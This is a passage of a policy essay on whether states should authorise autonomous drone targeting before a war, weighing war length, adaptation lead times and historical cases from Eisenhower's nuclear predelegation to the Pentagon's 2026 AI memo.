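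Rosen doubts that war makes it quicker to adopt new ways of fighting. Armies at war are good at improving what they already do. To do something new, they first have to find out that their old measure of success is misleading, then design and build something new and train people to use it. This often takes too long to have much influence on the war's outcome. Britain's tank is one of his cases. Officers proposed armoured trench-crossing machines in the winter of 1914–15, the army first used a few dozen in September 1916, and it massed more than 400 at Cambrai in November 1917. Going from idea to mass use took about three years of a war that lasted just over four.

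American submarines had a similar delay against Japan. Washington ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor, but the crews had trained to attack warships and to do so cautiously, and the Navy replaced many captains before the campaign worked. Their torpedoes also ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the Navy took 21 months to find and fix all the faults. The submarines did not cripple Japan's trade until 1944.

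Software shortens one step. A Ukrainian developer can send out a correction to a drone's tracking software overnight, whereas nobody could get a corrected torpedo to every submarine that quickly. A drone that steers itself at the end of its flight also needs a less skilled pilot, so autonomy reduces some of the training that Rosen thought so slow. Ukrainian schools teach a beginner to fly an attack drone in about a month, but the low hit rates of new pilots suggest that most of the learning happens afterwards.

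The other steps seem to take about as long as they did in 1916. Ukrainian volunteers were dropping grenades from drones in the first weeks of the invasion, but President Zelensky did not order a separate branch for unmanned forces until February 2024, two years later. Terminal guidance was in small trials in 2023 and on perhaps a few percent of drones in 2025. That is not obviously faster than the tank, although the tank needed heavy engineering and terminal guidance needed a cheap processor and some code. Ruzic thinks no peacetime military can copy the conditions in which Ukraine made these changes, with volunteers raising money for specific units within days and the public accepting risks it would otherwise refuse.

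The time needed for integration and testing may have changed since Rosen wrote. If AI systems take over much of the engineering as well as the flying, it could fall from months to weeks. The evidence from Ukraine ends too early to show this.

### The slowest layer

| Layer | Fastest good evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Under a day (US submarines, 1941); a 10-day target for US counter-drone legal reviews | A waiver, or rules already written |
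| Software update | Days to weeks | A computer already on the drone, and engineers in touch with crews |
| Recognition model | Days or weeks to train, up to years to collect data | Footage of the enemy under real conditions |
| Correcting or replacing hardware | About 12 to 19 months | A working design to start from |
| Operators and tactics | About a month for a basic pilot, two years for a separate service | Instructors and officers who already believe in it |
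| Mass production | About two years from trials to a small share of drones | Factories and imported parts |

Mass production is the slowest step that a state can't skip. Britain raised its drone deliveries to Ukraine from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, so output can grow tenfold in a year once a design works. But autonomous drones also have to carry a processor and a suitable camera, and in Ukraine, adding these to each airframe turned autonomy from a software problem into a manufacturing one.

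A war with China would probably make production slower still. Ukraine built its drone industry largely on motors, batteries and electronics from Chinese suppliers, who sold to both sides. Taiwan and the United States could not count on buying these parts. Doshi and colleagues estimate that even simple weapons could take up to two years to reach a useful scale. A state starting from nothing would probably need 18 months to three years to produce autonomous drones in the numbers that Ukraine uses.

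A state can add autonomy much faster if it already has thousands of drones with the right camera and computer on board and has only kept the software from choosing targets. It can skip the slowest layers and then needs only permission, an update and enough practice for crews to trust the result. Judging by Ukraine's experience, this takes weeks or a few months if nothing goes badly wrong, but the evidence on prewar weapons suggests that serious problems are common. Even this state would probably miss a deadline of day ten unless it had written and tested the software before the war.

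## When does a peacetime choice about autonomy decide a war?

Suppose Taiwan owns thousands of sea drones that could choose their own targets, but keeps that function switched off. If war comes, it needs sixty days to test the software against real jamming, change the rules and retrain its crews. If China's landing has failed by day sixty, Taiwan never needed the function. If Chinese troops hold Taipei by then, the function comes too late. If the two armies are still fighting over the beaches, people have died because of the delay, but the drones can still help.

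A state that keeps people in control in peacetime can therefore lose a war because of that choice only under two conditions. The settling time, *T*, has to be shorter than the lead time, *L*, and the missing autonomy has to be something that would have changed the result. Let *m* be the probability that it would have, *w* the chance that war comes while the weapons are in service, and *V* the value at stake, meaning how much worse defeat is than victory. Then:

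Expected loss from restraint = *w* × P(*T* < *L*) × *m* × *V*

The formula is a homemade simplification rather than an established model, and nobody has measured *m*. It is still useful for separating questions that people tend to argue about together.

Delegating early makes sense only if the expected loss from restraint is larger than the added risk from accidents, machines that make a crisis worse, and loss of control. A state runs much of that risk even if no war comes.

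Hendrycks et al. describe an extreme case, a leader who faces a 99 percent chance of defeat without AI weapons and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with them. For that leader, war is certain, *T* is always shorter than *L*, and *m* is about 0.99. The case for delegating weakens if war is less likely, if *T* is less often shorter than *L*, or if *m* is lower.

### What past wars suggest

Nobody seems to have collected settling times for many wars, so the table uses the length of each war in place of *T*, taken from the data Ellis published on freerangestats.info. It gives the chance of losing the war because of restraint, assuming that a war has begun.

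| Lead time | Wars already over by then | Risk if *m* = 0.1 | Risk if *m* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 days | 33% | 3% | 13% |
| 139 days | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 261 days | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| 1,141 days | 87% | 9% | 35% |

The first three rows roughly fit a state that already has suitable drones and needs to add software, permission and practice. The last row fits a state that starts from nothing and needs about three years. The 87 percent in that row comes from Ellis's estimate that four in five wars that reach day 74 end by day 1,141.

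Cutting the lead time from three years to 74 days, a factor of about fifteen, lowers the risk only from 35 to 13 percent. Past wars varied widely in length, and a third of them ended before even the faster state would have been ready.

These figures also shrink when multiplied by the chance of war. If a leader puts that chance at one in five, the 27 percent in the table becomes about 5 percent.

### Which disagreement matters more

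A war over Taiwan would not be a random draw from the past two centuries. Some analysts expect the opening weeks to settle it, and others expect years of fighting. Suppose the first group puts the chance that *T* is shorter than *L* at 0.7 and the second at 0.3. People also disagree about *m*, so suppose sceptics put it at 0.1 and believers at 0.4.

| Chance that the war is too short to adapt | Risk if *m* = 0.1 | Risk if *m* = 0.4 |
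|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 28% |

Switching sides on the war's length changes the estimated risk by a factor of a little over two, while switching sides on *m* changes it by a factor of four. If war were certain and defeat were as bad as the catastrophe, a leader weighing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe should delegate in both cases where *m* is 0.4 and in neither case where *m* is 0.1. Two such leaders who agreed about *m* would therefore make the same choice even if they disagreed about how long the war would last.

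That result depends partly on the numbers. If evidence narrowed *m* to between 0.2 and 0.4, the dispute about length would matter slightly more. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent, only a leader who accepted both the short war and the higher *m* should delegate. But *m* will probably stay the more uncertain of the two. Historical data, wargames and missile counts all provide evidence about the length of a war, and an estimated chance of a short war over Taiwan much below 0.1 or above 0.9 is hard to defend. Someone could reasonably put *m* at 0.02 for one system and 0.5 for another.

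The chance of war also affects which systems these disputes matter for. If that chance is one in five, the four risks fall to between 0.6 and 5.6 percent. None of them then justifies a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and for even the largest to do so, war would have to be more likely than about one in three. Now suppose a single sea drone were certain to sink a ferry by mistake at some point, and that this were a thousandth as bad as losing the war. That harm is equivalent to a 0.1 percent chance of losing the war, which is still below all four risks, so a state should allow the drone to choose its targets whichever side is right about how long the war would last.

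The two disputes therefore matter mostly for systems in between, such as software that assigns targets across a whole fleet. If delegating to it carried a 2 percent risk, the choice would again depend on *m*.

### What is known about *m*

The 2023 CSIS wargame gave neither side swarms of autonomous drones. In the runs with the most likely assumptions, the defenders did so well that more autonomy could hardly have improved the results. Most of the runs that favoured China ended in stalemate, and in those a drone force that kept sinking ships through heavy jamming might well have changed the outcome. So *m* is probably small if the defenders are as strong as the designers thought likely, and larger if the fight is close. The United States has since used up missiles against Iran, which has made a close fight more likely. Chinese swarms would also matter.

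The kind of decision also matters. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. War rarely meets them. The article notes the irony that if AI makes war change faster, it undermines a condition AI needs to work well.

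Identifying a landing ship in a known stretch of water comes fairly close to meeting the conditions, although an enemy would try to confuse the system with smoke and decoys. Deciding where a fleet should fight is much further from meeting them. AI systems have become much better at long chains of reasoning since the article appeared in 2023, so the condition about reasoning is a weaker objection now, but examples of great-power war are still scarce. If this is right, *m* tends to be highest for narrow tasks, which are also the least dangerous to delegate.

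### Expected length and actual length

Combining the length leaders expect with the length they get gives four cases.

| | The war is short | The war is long |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders expected a short war** | The state fights with the autonomy it chose beforehand, including any faults | The state has run years of accident risk for a lead that its rival has time to copy |
| **Leaders expected a long war** | Operators are still approving each attack when the outcome becomes irreversible | The state adds autonomy after seeing what works, provided its factories and crews survive the opening |

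Restraint can lose the war only in the bottom left cell, where it does so with probability *m*. If *m* is 0.1, nine in ten states in that cell would have had the same result with or without the autonomy. If *m* is 0.4, the autonomy would have changed the result for four in ten.

Delegating early can go to waste even in the top left cell, if the autonomy doesn't matter or doesn't work.

### Where the test could mislead

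The outcome of a war can become irreversible long before the fighting stops. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* notes that the 2003 Iraq war dragged on after the quick overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Anything his army might have learned in the third month would have come too late to save him. If the outcome typically became irreversible halfway through a war, a lead time of 70 days would be too long in half of past wars rather than about a third. In a landing on Taiwan, the outcome could be settled much earlier relative to the end of the war, since the CSIS runs often showed by day ten whether the troops ashore could hold on, while the fighting might last for months. Using the whole length of a war in place of *T* therefore makes restraint look safer than it is.

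Some short wars also leave time to adapt. The 2025 war between Israel and Iran lasted twelve days without settling much, and both sides had eight months to change their weapons before the next one.

The formula also assumes that the rival doesn't adapt. Scharre (2015), a specialist in autonomous weapons, used the machine gun to show the US Senate what happens when everyone gets a new weapon. Britain used an early machine gun, the Maxim, to help conquer parts of Africa against opponents who had nothing like it. At the Somme in 1916 the Germans had machine guns too, and 20,000 British soldiers died in a day. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the same point about the First World War, in which the trench lines barely moved for years because each side's new weapons and tactics met new ones from the other. A rival has little time to find a countermeasure in a three-week war but plenty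 in a three-year war. A long war therefore makes a head start less valuable, and it also gives the state that is behind more time to catch up.

A state could protect its head start by keeping its autonomous weapons secret, but a rival that doesn't know about them may attack by mistake. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, uses a standard model in which two governments compare a deal with what they would expect to get by fighting. A state that becomes visibly stronger should get better terms without a war, but a weapon that works only by surprise can't deter a rival that is unaware of it. Automation can also reduce each side's casualties, which makes fighting more attractive to both governments. Lindsay concludes that the overall effect is indeterminate.

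The choice to delegate may therefore change *w*, which the formula treats as fixed. Delegating could make war less likely or more likely. A rival that sees restraint as weakness, and thinks the restrained state needs two months to adapt, has a reason to attack and try to win within that time. But Brookings warns that aggressors often talk themselves into war with a theory of quick victory built on new technology, and that AI could suggest a way to kill an enemy's leaders at the start. On that view, an attacker that delegates becomes more likely to start a war.

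Autonomy that a state built before the war may also fail the first time it faces the enemy, as several Western drones did in Ukraine. Parnas, the critic of Reagan's missile shield, explained why this is hard to avoid. Programmers have to make assumptions about enemy weapons when they decide how the software recognises a target and filters out noise. If the enemy can change the weapons' characteristics on the day of battle, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors". Modern systems rely less on hand-written rules and learn from examples, but those examples also come from before the battle. So *m* has to include the chance that the system works. A believer who gives working drones a 0.4 chance of changing the result, and thinks they have an even chance of failing on first use, should put *m* at 0.2.

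Failures can also kill civilians. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used AI-supported software to help strike more than 1,000 targets, and one strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon has not released its findings. People were supposed to check the targets, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that they have very little time to do so.

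More autonomy could also make a war harder to stop. Scharre told Rodriguez, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that nobody knows a good way to control escalation, or end a war, when machines fight faster than people can follow. He thought it might take several decades for war to speed up that much. If he is right, the early risks of delegation are mostly smaller accidents, and the larger danger of losing control of a war grows as machines take over more of the fighting.

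The formula treats *L* as fixed, but heavy early losses can lengthen it, sometimes indefinitely. Suppose a blockade stops processors and cameras from reaching Taiwan in the first week. Engineers abroad could still send software by satellite to the drones already there, but Taiwan might never be able to build more. *L* would then exceed *T* however long the war lasted, and Taiwan would have to rely on the hardware it had at the start. American factories are much harder for China to reach, so waiting is riskier for Taiwan than for the United States, even in the same war. A Taiwanese planner therefore has more reason to put the camera and computer on every drone in advance, whatever the rules say about using them.

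Finally, the test measures only whether a state loses the war. An army that adapts in the fourth month and wins in the twentieth has still lost soldiers in the first three months whom better weapons might have saved. Those losses could matter a great deal to a democracy worried about public support.

### Would AI itself make wars shorter?

If AI shortened wars, *T* would fall and peacetime choices would matter more. In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the retired American general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain predict "hyperwar", in which people set broad goals and machines make nearly all the decisions that follow. Fighting would speed up because software doesn't tire and can make many decisions at once, so a large group of weapons could gather, strike together and scatter almost instantly. Armies of machines would also need fewer supplies.

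Allen and Husain use two fictional attacks on an American destroyer to argue that the more autonomous side will have the decisive edge. In the first, hackers disable the ship's sensors and lock its defences, a swarm arrives, and within minutes the captain has to abandon ship. In the second, an AI defence system stops the hackers within microseconds and warns the fleet. The captain then releases a defensive swarm, and the ship survives with fires, flooding and casualties.

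This supports a high *m* for defending a ship against a swarm, where nobody has time to approve each shot. It is much weaker evidence about the length of wars, because both stories describe a single battle, and a navy could win many such battles and still be fighting a year later.

Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, expects AI to make wars longer. Her argument in *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (Konaev 2019) draws mainly on fighting in cities. AI could sort drone footage and suggest targets much faster than analysts, which would speed up individual fights. But robots could also scout ahead, deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, which would keep more soldiers alive and supplied. Since heavy casualties are one of the main reasons governments lose support for a war, leaders would have less reason to stop. Her example is the American drone campaign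 against terrorist groups, which by then had lasted nearly two decades with broad public support, partly because it put few American lives at risk.

Her argument applies best to a strong state fighting a weaker one far from home. In the CSIS game, the United States and its allies lost hundreds of aircraft and many ships within weeks, and drones would not have spared most of those crews. But her argument could apply to the later stages of a war over Taiwan. If cheap machines took over a blockade after both sides had lost their best ships, neither public would face many new casualties, and the fighting could continue for a long time.

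Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give a more general reason to doubt that AI will bring quick victories. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they argue that AI makes prediction easier, for instance by filling in what a blurred image probably shows. This makes good data and clear judgment about what to do more valuable, because prediction depends on them, but neither is reliably available in war. Armies that adopt AI would need more complex organisations to provide them, and the enemy would attack the data and the people who make the judgments. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), they predict friction and controversy instead of "rapid robotic wars". In an earlier paper for Brookings (2020), they suggested that automating parts of a decision could make it harder to reach a decision at all, in a headquarters or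 on the battlefield. The war in Ukraine gives their view some support. Lindsay notes that both sides use drones there, which has intensified the war of attrition without ending it.

The war with Iran is the closest thing to a test so far. According to CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, by a former White House intelligence chief and a former Google manager, AI-generated target lists may have given American leaders the impression before the war that they could win quickly and at low risk. The commander of American forces in the region said AI tools had cut some targeting work from hours or days to seconds. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. By July, according to a report that O'Connor cites, the same commander was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces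 and oil tankers.

The extra speed did not remove Iran's means of staying in the war. Iran is larger than France, Germany, Britain and Italy combined, and its crews could launch small drones from the back of pickup trucks. It had also authorized lower-ranking units in advance to attack, so they kept firing after their commanders died, as Park explains in *“6주 지났는데 끝이 안 보인다”…이란 전쟁, AI도 못 끝낸 전쟁*, a South Korean newspaper column on why AI could not end the war. Iran had predelegated authority to people instead of machines. This may be the best recent example of a peacetime choice about authority that mattered on the first day of a war, when there was no time to make it.

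Feldstein thinks American leaders confused speed and scale with victory. That seems right about Iran, but Iran's case is weaker evidence about Taiwan. Iran's government could win by surviving, and nobody was trying to occupy the country. A fleet invading Taiwan would have to cross a known strait by a certain time, and if faster targeting sank enough of it in the first week, the landing would fail. AI is more likely to shorten a battle that has a physical objective and a deadline than a war over whether a government will give in.

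The 2025 war supports this reading. Israel fought the same enemy with similar tools, and that war ended in twelve days. The Daily Star's opinion article *How AI shaped the Iran-Israel 12-day war* treats AI as the centrepiece of the campaign, and AI was at least as prominent in the 2026 war, which was still going almost nine months after it began. The two wars differed much more in their aims than in their technology. In 2026 the attackers began by killing Iran's supreme leader, and the Trump administration spoke early on of changing the regime.

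Even if AI does shorten wars, peacetime choices don't automatically matter more, because the test compares *T* with *L*. Allen and Husain point out that one machine can copy everything it has learned to thousands of others, whereas an army has to train each new pilot. The same copying would help a state that waited. If AI halved both the settling time and the lead time, restraint would be as risky as before. Restraint would be riskier if AI sped up the fighting but not manufacturing, since a state can copy a drone's software overnight but still has to build the drone.

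## Does expecting a short war lead states to delegate in peacetime?

A leader who expects a three-week war has to make some choices about autonomy beforehand that could wait until the start of a three-year war. If that leader buys autonomous drones, a rival that sees them arriving will expect to do worse at the start of a war and build its own. If governments reason this way, believing that a war would be short could lead both sides to delegate before any war begins, even if the belief is wrong.

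Suppose a state sees a 20 percent chance of war and, if war comes, a 70 percent chance that it ends before the state can adapt. The state is considering software that assigns targets across a whole fleet, and it thinks the added danger is as bad as a 2 percent chance of losing the war. While its rival keeps people in control, the state thinks the software has a 10 percent chance of deciding such a war. Going without the software then carries a 1.4 percent risk of losing, which is below 2 percent, so the state doesn't delegate. When the rival adopts similar software, the state fears that its own operators could not keep up in the first days, and it raises its 10 percent estimate to 30 percent. The risk of going without the software rises to 4.2 percent, so the state delegates.

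Another state might agree about everything except the length of the war, and put the chance that it would be too short at 0.3. The rival's choice raises this state's risk from restraint from 0.6 to 1.8 percent, which is still below 2 percent, so it keeps people in control. These invented numbers illustrate how a rival's choice can lead a state that expects a short war to delegate without changing the decision of one that expects a long war.

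Fear of a short war is a stronger reason to build autonomous systems early than to authorise their use early. Building drones and testing their software takes months or years, while authorising their use can take a day. A government could keep autonomous target selection switched off on its drones and plan to allow it in the first hour of a war. It needs to give permission beforehand only if it expects to have less than an hour to decide, or fears that the people who could give permission will be dead or out of reach.

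The rival's reaction is harder to predict. A software setting doesn't show up in budgets and exercises the way drones do. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a state would struggle to demonstrate its automation before a crisis because the automation is in software. Rivals therefore have to guess, and a nervous government may respond to delegation that never happened.

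### The fear of losing too fast

Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have both explained why speed tempts governments to delegate and why it could make a crisis more dangerous.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rivals less safe. If one side automates to react faster, the other has to follow, and neither ends up ahead. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if they made bad ones.

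Scharre compares the resulting loss of control to sudden stock market crashes that programs trading in milliseconds have contributed to. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more concerned with nuclear-armed leaders, who might fear losing a conventional war before they could make a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons. This fear could push them towards launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles) or predelegation (authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). In remarks reported by NTI's *Risky Business*, he noted that a country fighting at machine speed can win faster but also lose faster.

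Horowitz expects the danger to depend on how confident a state is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this can safely wait, so it has little reason to give machines or junior commanders more authority.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that AI will make nuclear war more likely. Militaries want weapons that work, and the difficulty of proving that AI systems do has slowed their adoption in the United States. Leaders dislike limiting their own options. Their nuclear plans already allow for a conventional war going badly and quickly, and better software might detect a launch sooner and give them more time to think. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say which side is right. He suggests that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. If so, a state that hurries because it expects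 a war soon would be delegating while people still trust AI too much.

Rushed testing can be dangerous even in peacetime. Scharre describes how the programme for the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, saved time by running only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash that killed 19 Americans in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign rival was involved, so competition between states doesn't explain every skipped test.

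### Eisenhower's instructions

In peacetime in the 1950s, President Eisenhower delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons to other people because he expected to have no time to make it himself once a war began.

American policy in the mid-1950s left the use of nuclear weapons to the president. *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, a policy paper from that time that Wellerstein (2020) reproduces, allowed authority to be given in advance, but only if the president decided to give it. Eisenhower began by approving instructions, also in the mid-1950s, for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he soon came to support wider instructions for cases in which commanders had no time to ask him or could not reach him.

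Eisenhower approved these wider instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The most likely case was a nuclear attack on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Defense Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The instructions also covered a sudden attack on major American forces in Europe. The officers who could then respond included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to the National Security Archive.

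Eisenhower's officials tried to limit what commanders could do. A February 1957 draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, included in *The President and the Bomb*, limits commanders to the size and number of weapons, and the military targets, that are necessary. It also requires them to report to the president immediately afterwards. The National Security Archive finds that presidents were willing to permit almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. It adds that they delegated authority in advance partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. This would make sense if they thought a commander with written limits was less dangerous than one who had to improvise.

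Eisenhower behaved differently when he expected to have time. In the summer of 1958, some of his commanders wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait. He overruled them, according to The New York Sun. He may simply have thought using them was a terrible idea, but a blockade lasts weeks, so he also had no need to decide in advance.

The government did not officially confirm any of this until 1998, almost forty years later, when it released heavily censored documents. A House committee had held a hearing on predelegation in 1976. The National Security Archive (2001) published the instructions themselves, which it had been requesting since 1993. Because the instructions were secret, if the Soviet Union was responding to American predelegation, it must have guessed at it or learned of it from spies.

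The released documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions they inherited. In 1998, more than six years after the Soviet Union broke up, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed. It is unclear how many commanders ever held the authority. Each later president may have judged the instructions useful, or may have found it easier to leave them in place than to withdraw them.

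### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union may have delegated part of the same decision to a machine. Horowitz and colleagues describe Perimeter, a system that officers would have activated in a crisis. Its sensors would have monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system would have checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would have given launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They would then have fired rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos while flying over the country.

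On this account, Perimeter still left the final decision to people, but bypassed everyone who would normally have made it. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was and whether it ever went into service.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though the system could have deterred an attack. Former officers say it was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning of attack may want to launch before losing the missiles. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. So a government may delegate to slow its own decisions.

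### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Once its radio link fails, a drone launched from Taiwan's west coast is in a similar position to Eisenhower's commanders. It can't receive new orders, so it has to act on instructions given before the attack.

But Eisenhower already had the bombs, aircraft and crews, so only permission was missing. A state that wants autonomous drones also needs software, data and factories, and early permission is useless without them. Eisenhower was also planning for an attack that could cut him off within minutes. In the most likely runs of the CSIS wargame, China's landing took about ten days to fail, which is long enough for a general to reach a president.

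The commanders were also experienced officers. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a person can follow an ambiguous instruction such as "use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war", and that he isn't sure AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. He gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a malfunction.

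Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, objected that today's language models understand context and stakes much better than the rigid programs of the 1980s, and that developers can train them to be cautious. That is a fair point, and a model might well have found five missiles suspicious. But engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks, since there are no real ones to learn from, so nobody could be sure how it would behave in a real crisis.

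Mistakes by nuclear commanders and by drones also differ in scale. A commander's error could have killed millions of people, while a single sea drone might sink a ferry. No commander ever used the authority, so nobody knows how good the safeguards were. Crews would use sea drones often enough in exercises to find many faults, although one fault in shared software could affect thousands of drones on the same day.

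### The memo and the company that refused

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memo prioritizing faster adoption of military AI. Lawfare quotes an order, apparently the same one, in which he calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want.

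Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently" removed Directive 3000.09's requirement of human judgment over the use of force. This looks mistaken, because Bloomberg News still described the rule as current policy in June, in an article carried by NDTV. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons and wrote this within weeks of the memo.

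Hegseth uses "speed" to mean how fast the military buys and fields AI, not how fast battles are fought. A government could want that for a war of any length. In the memo, he accepts a higher risk of malfunction in order to field AI sooner, which is closest to the danger Scharre sees in skipped tests.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which supplied models for its classified networks, was over which uses the company would permit. Anthropic kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and refused to allow mass surveillance of American citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. On 27 February Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted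 the government's new condition of "any lawful use". Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and went to court, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

The Pentagon may have rejected Anthropic's limits because it might need autonomous weapons at short notice and would not want to ask a company first, even if it did not want the weapons immediately. A planner who expects a three-week war has the most reason to remove that step in peacetime. But any large customer would resent a supplier's veto, and the published accounts of the dispute don't report Hegseth mentioning how long a war would last.

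### The targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg reported in June. A new chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a person starts each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It adds that the United States "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI.

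This is an official version of the argument that rivalry forces delegation, and it mentions both the speed of battle and the fear of a rival. It is a prediction in a chapter about the future and does not authorize commanders to do anything. The same publication warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and says that relying on it completely raises serious moral and legal problems. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting concludes that automation does not replace human thinking.

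When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The official did not define "critical", and the department could change its practice without breaking its own rules.

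The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision drew on exercises and wargames, among other sources. If these stopped after the first few days of fighting, as many US–China games reportedly do, they would have made speed at the start look more important than it would be in a long war.

### A command named after a battle

In April Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, under an existing headquarters. On 30 September he announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots across the armed forces. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Hegseth presented the longbow as a cheap new technology that beat expensive armour. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention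 who won the Hundred Years' War, which ended in a French victory almost forty years after the battle.

The command's mission suggests that someone in the Pentagon has thought about the rest of the war. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that it would build and sustain unmanned forces to "operationalize adaptation and deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Adaptation takes time, and persistent combat power matters to a force that expects to keep fighting after it has used up its initial stocks.

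Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more to stop each attack than the attack cost. If a defender fires a million-dollar missile at a $35,000 drone, it spends far more than the attacker even when the missile hits. That difference can decide a war in which both sides have to keep replacing what they fire, but in a two-week war nobody has time to buy replacements. Cheap weapons still help in a short war, since the same budget buys more of them for the first day.

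The United States is therefore preparing for both kinds of war. The targeting doctrine gives speed as the reason machines might have to decide, while the command's mission is mostly about production and learning. A leader who expects a long war also has good reasons to spend on unmanned weapons in peacetime, because building factories and training crews takes a long time. That leader has much less reason to settle in advance which decisions the machines will make.

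In the memo, West and Strasiser want to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. A unified command needs legislation, but they wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. The short deadlines could reflect fear of a war by 2027, but they could also reflect a wish to have the command running before the administration leaves office.

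### What is known about China

Chinese planners have strong reasons to want a quick war over Taiwan, so China should be one of the first places to look for peacetime delegation.

Scharre notes that some Chinese scholars describe a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare", its term for war shaped by AI, was on the horizon. Horowitz and colleagues cite translated military and industry documents that show intense research on autonomous combat systems in the air and elsewhere.

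They also report a fear that Horowitz's theory would predict. Chinese officials worried that their early-warning systems could miss a surprise attack on China's nuclear forces, and this worried them more than a false alarm. Part of their investment in AI for decision-making was meant to help troops recognise and answer such an attack sooner. China has since enlarged its nuclear arsenal considerably, which should make the fear less urgent.

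All of this is weak evidence of what Chinese forces would do in a war. Generals may not act on what scholars write about a singularity, and much of the analysis dates from between 2017 and 2021, before the recent advances in AI. American analysts chose which documents to translate, and they were looking for threats. A research programme may also fail, as Replicator's trouble in the United States shows. There seems to be no reliable public count of Chinese weapons that select their own targets, and the rules their crews would follow are secret.

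There is some evidence against this. China, like the United States, Britain and France, has said it will not integrate AI into the key decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of those decisions. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about nuclear powers as a whole. China's promise also doesn't cover drones that attack ships.

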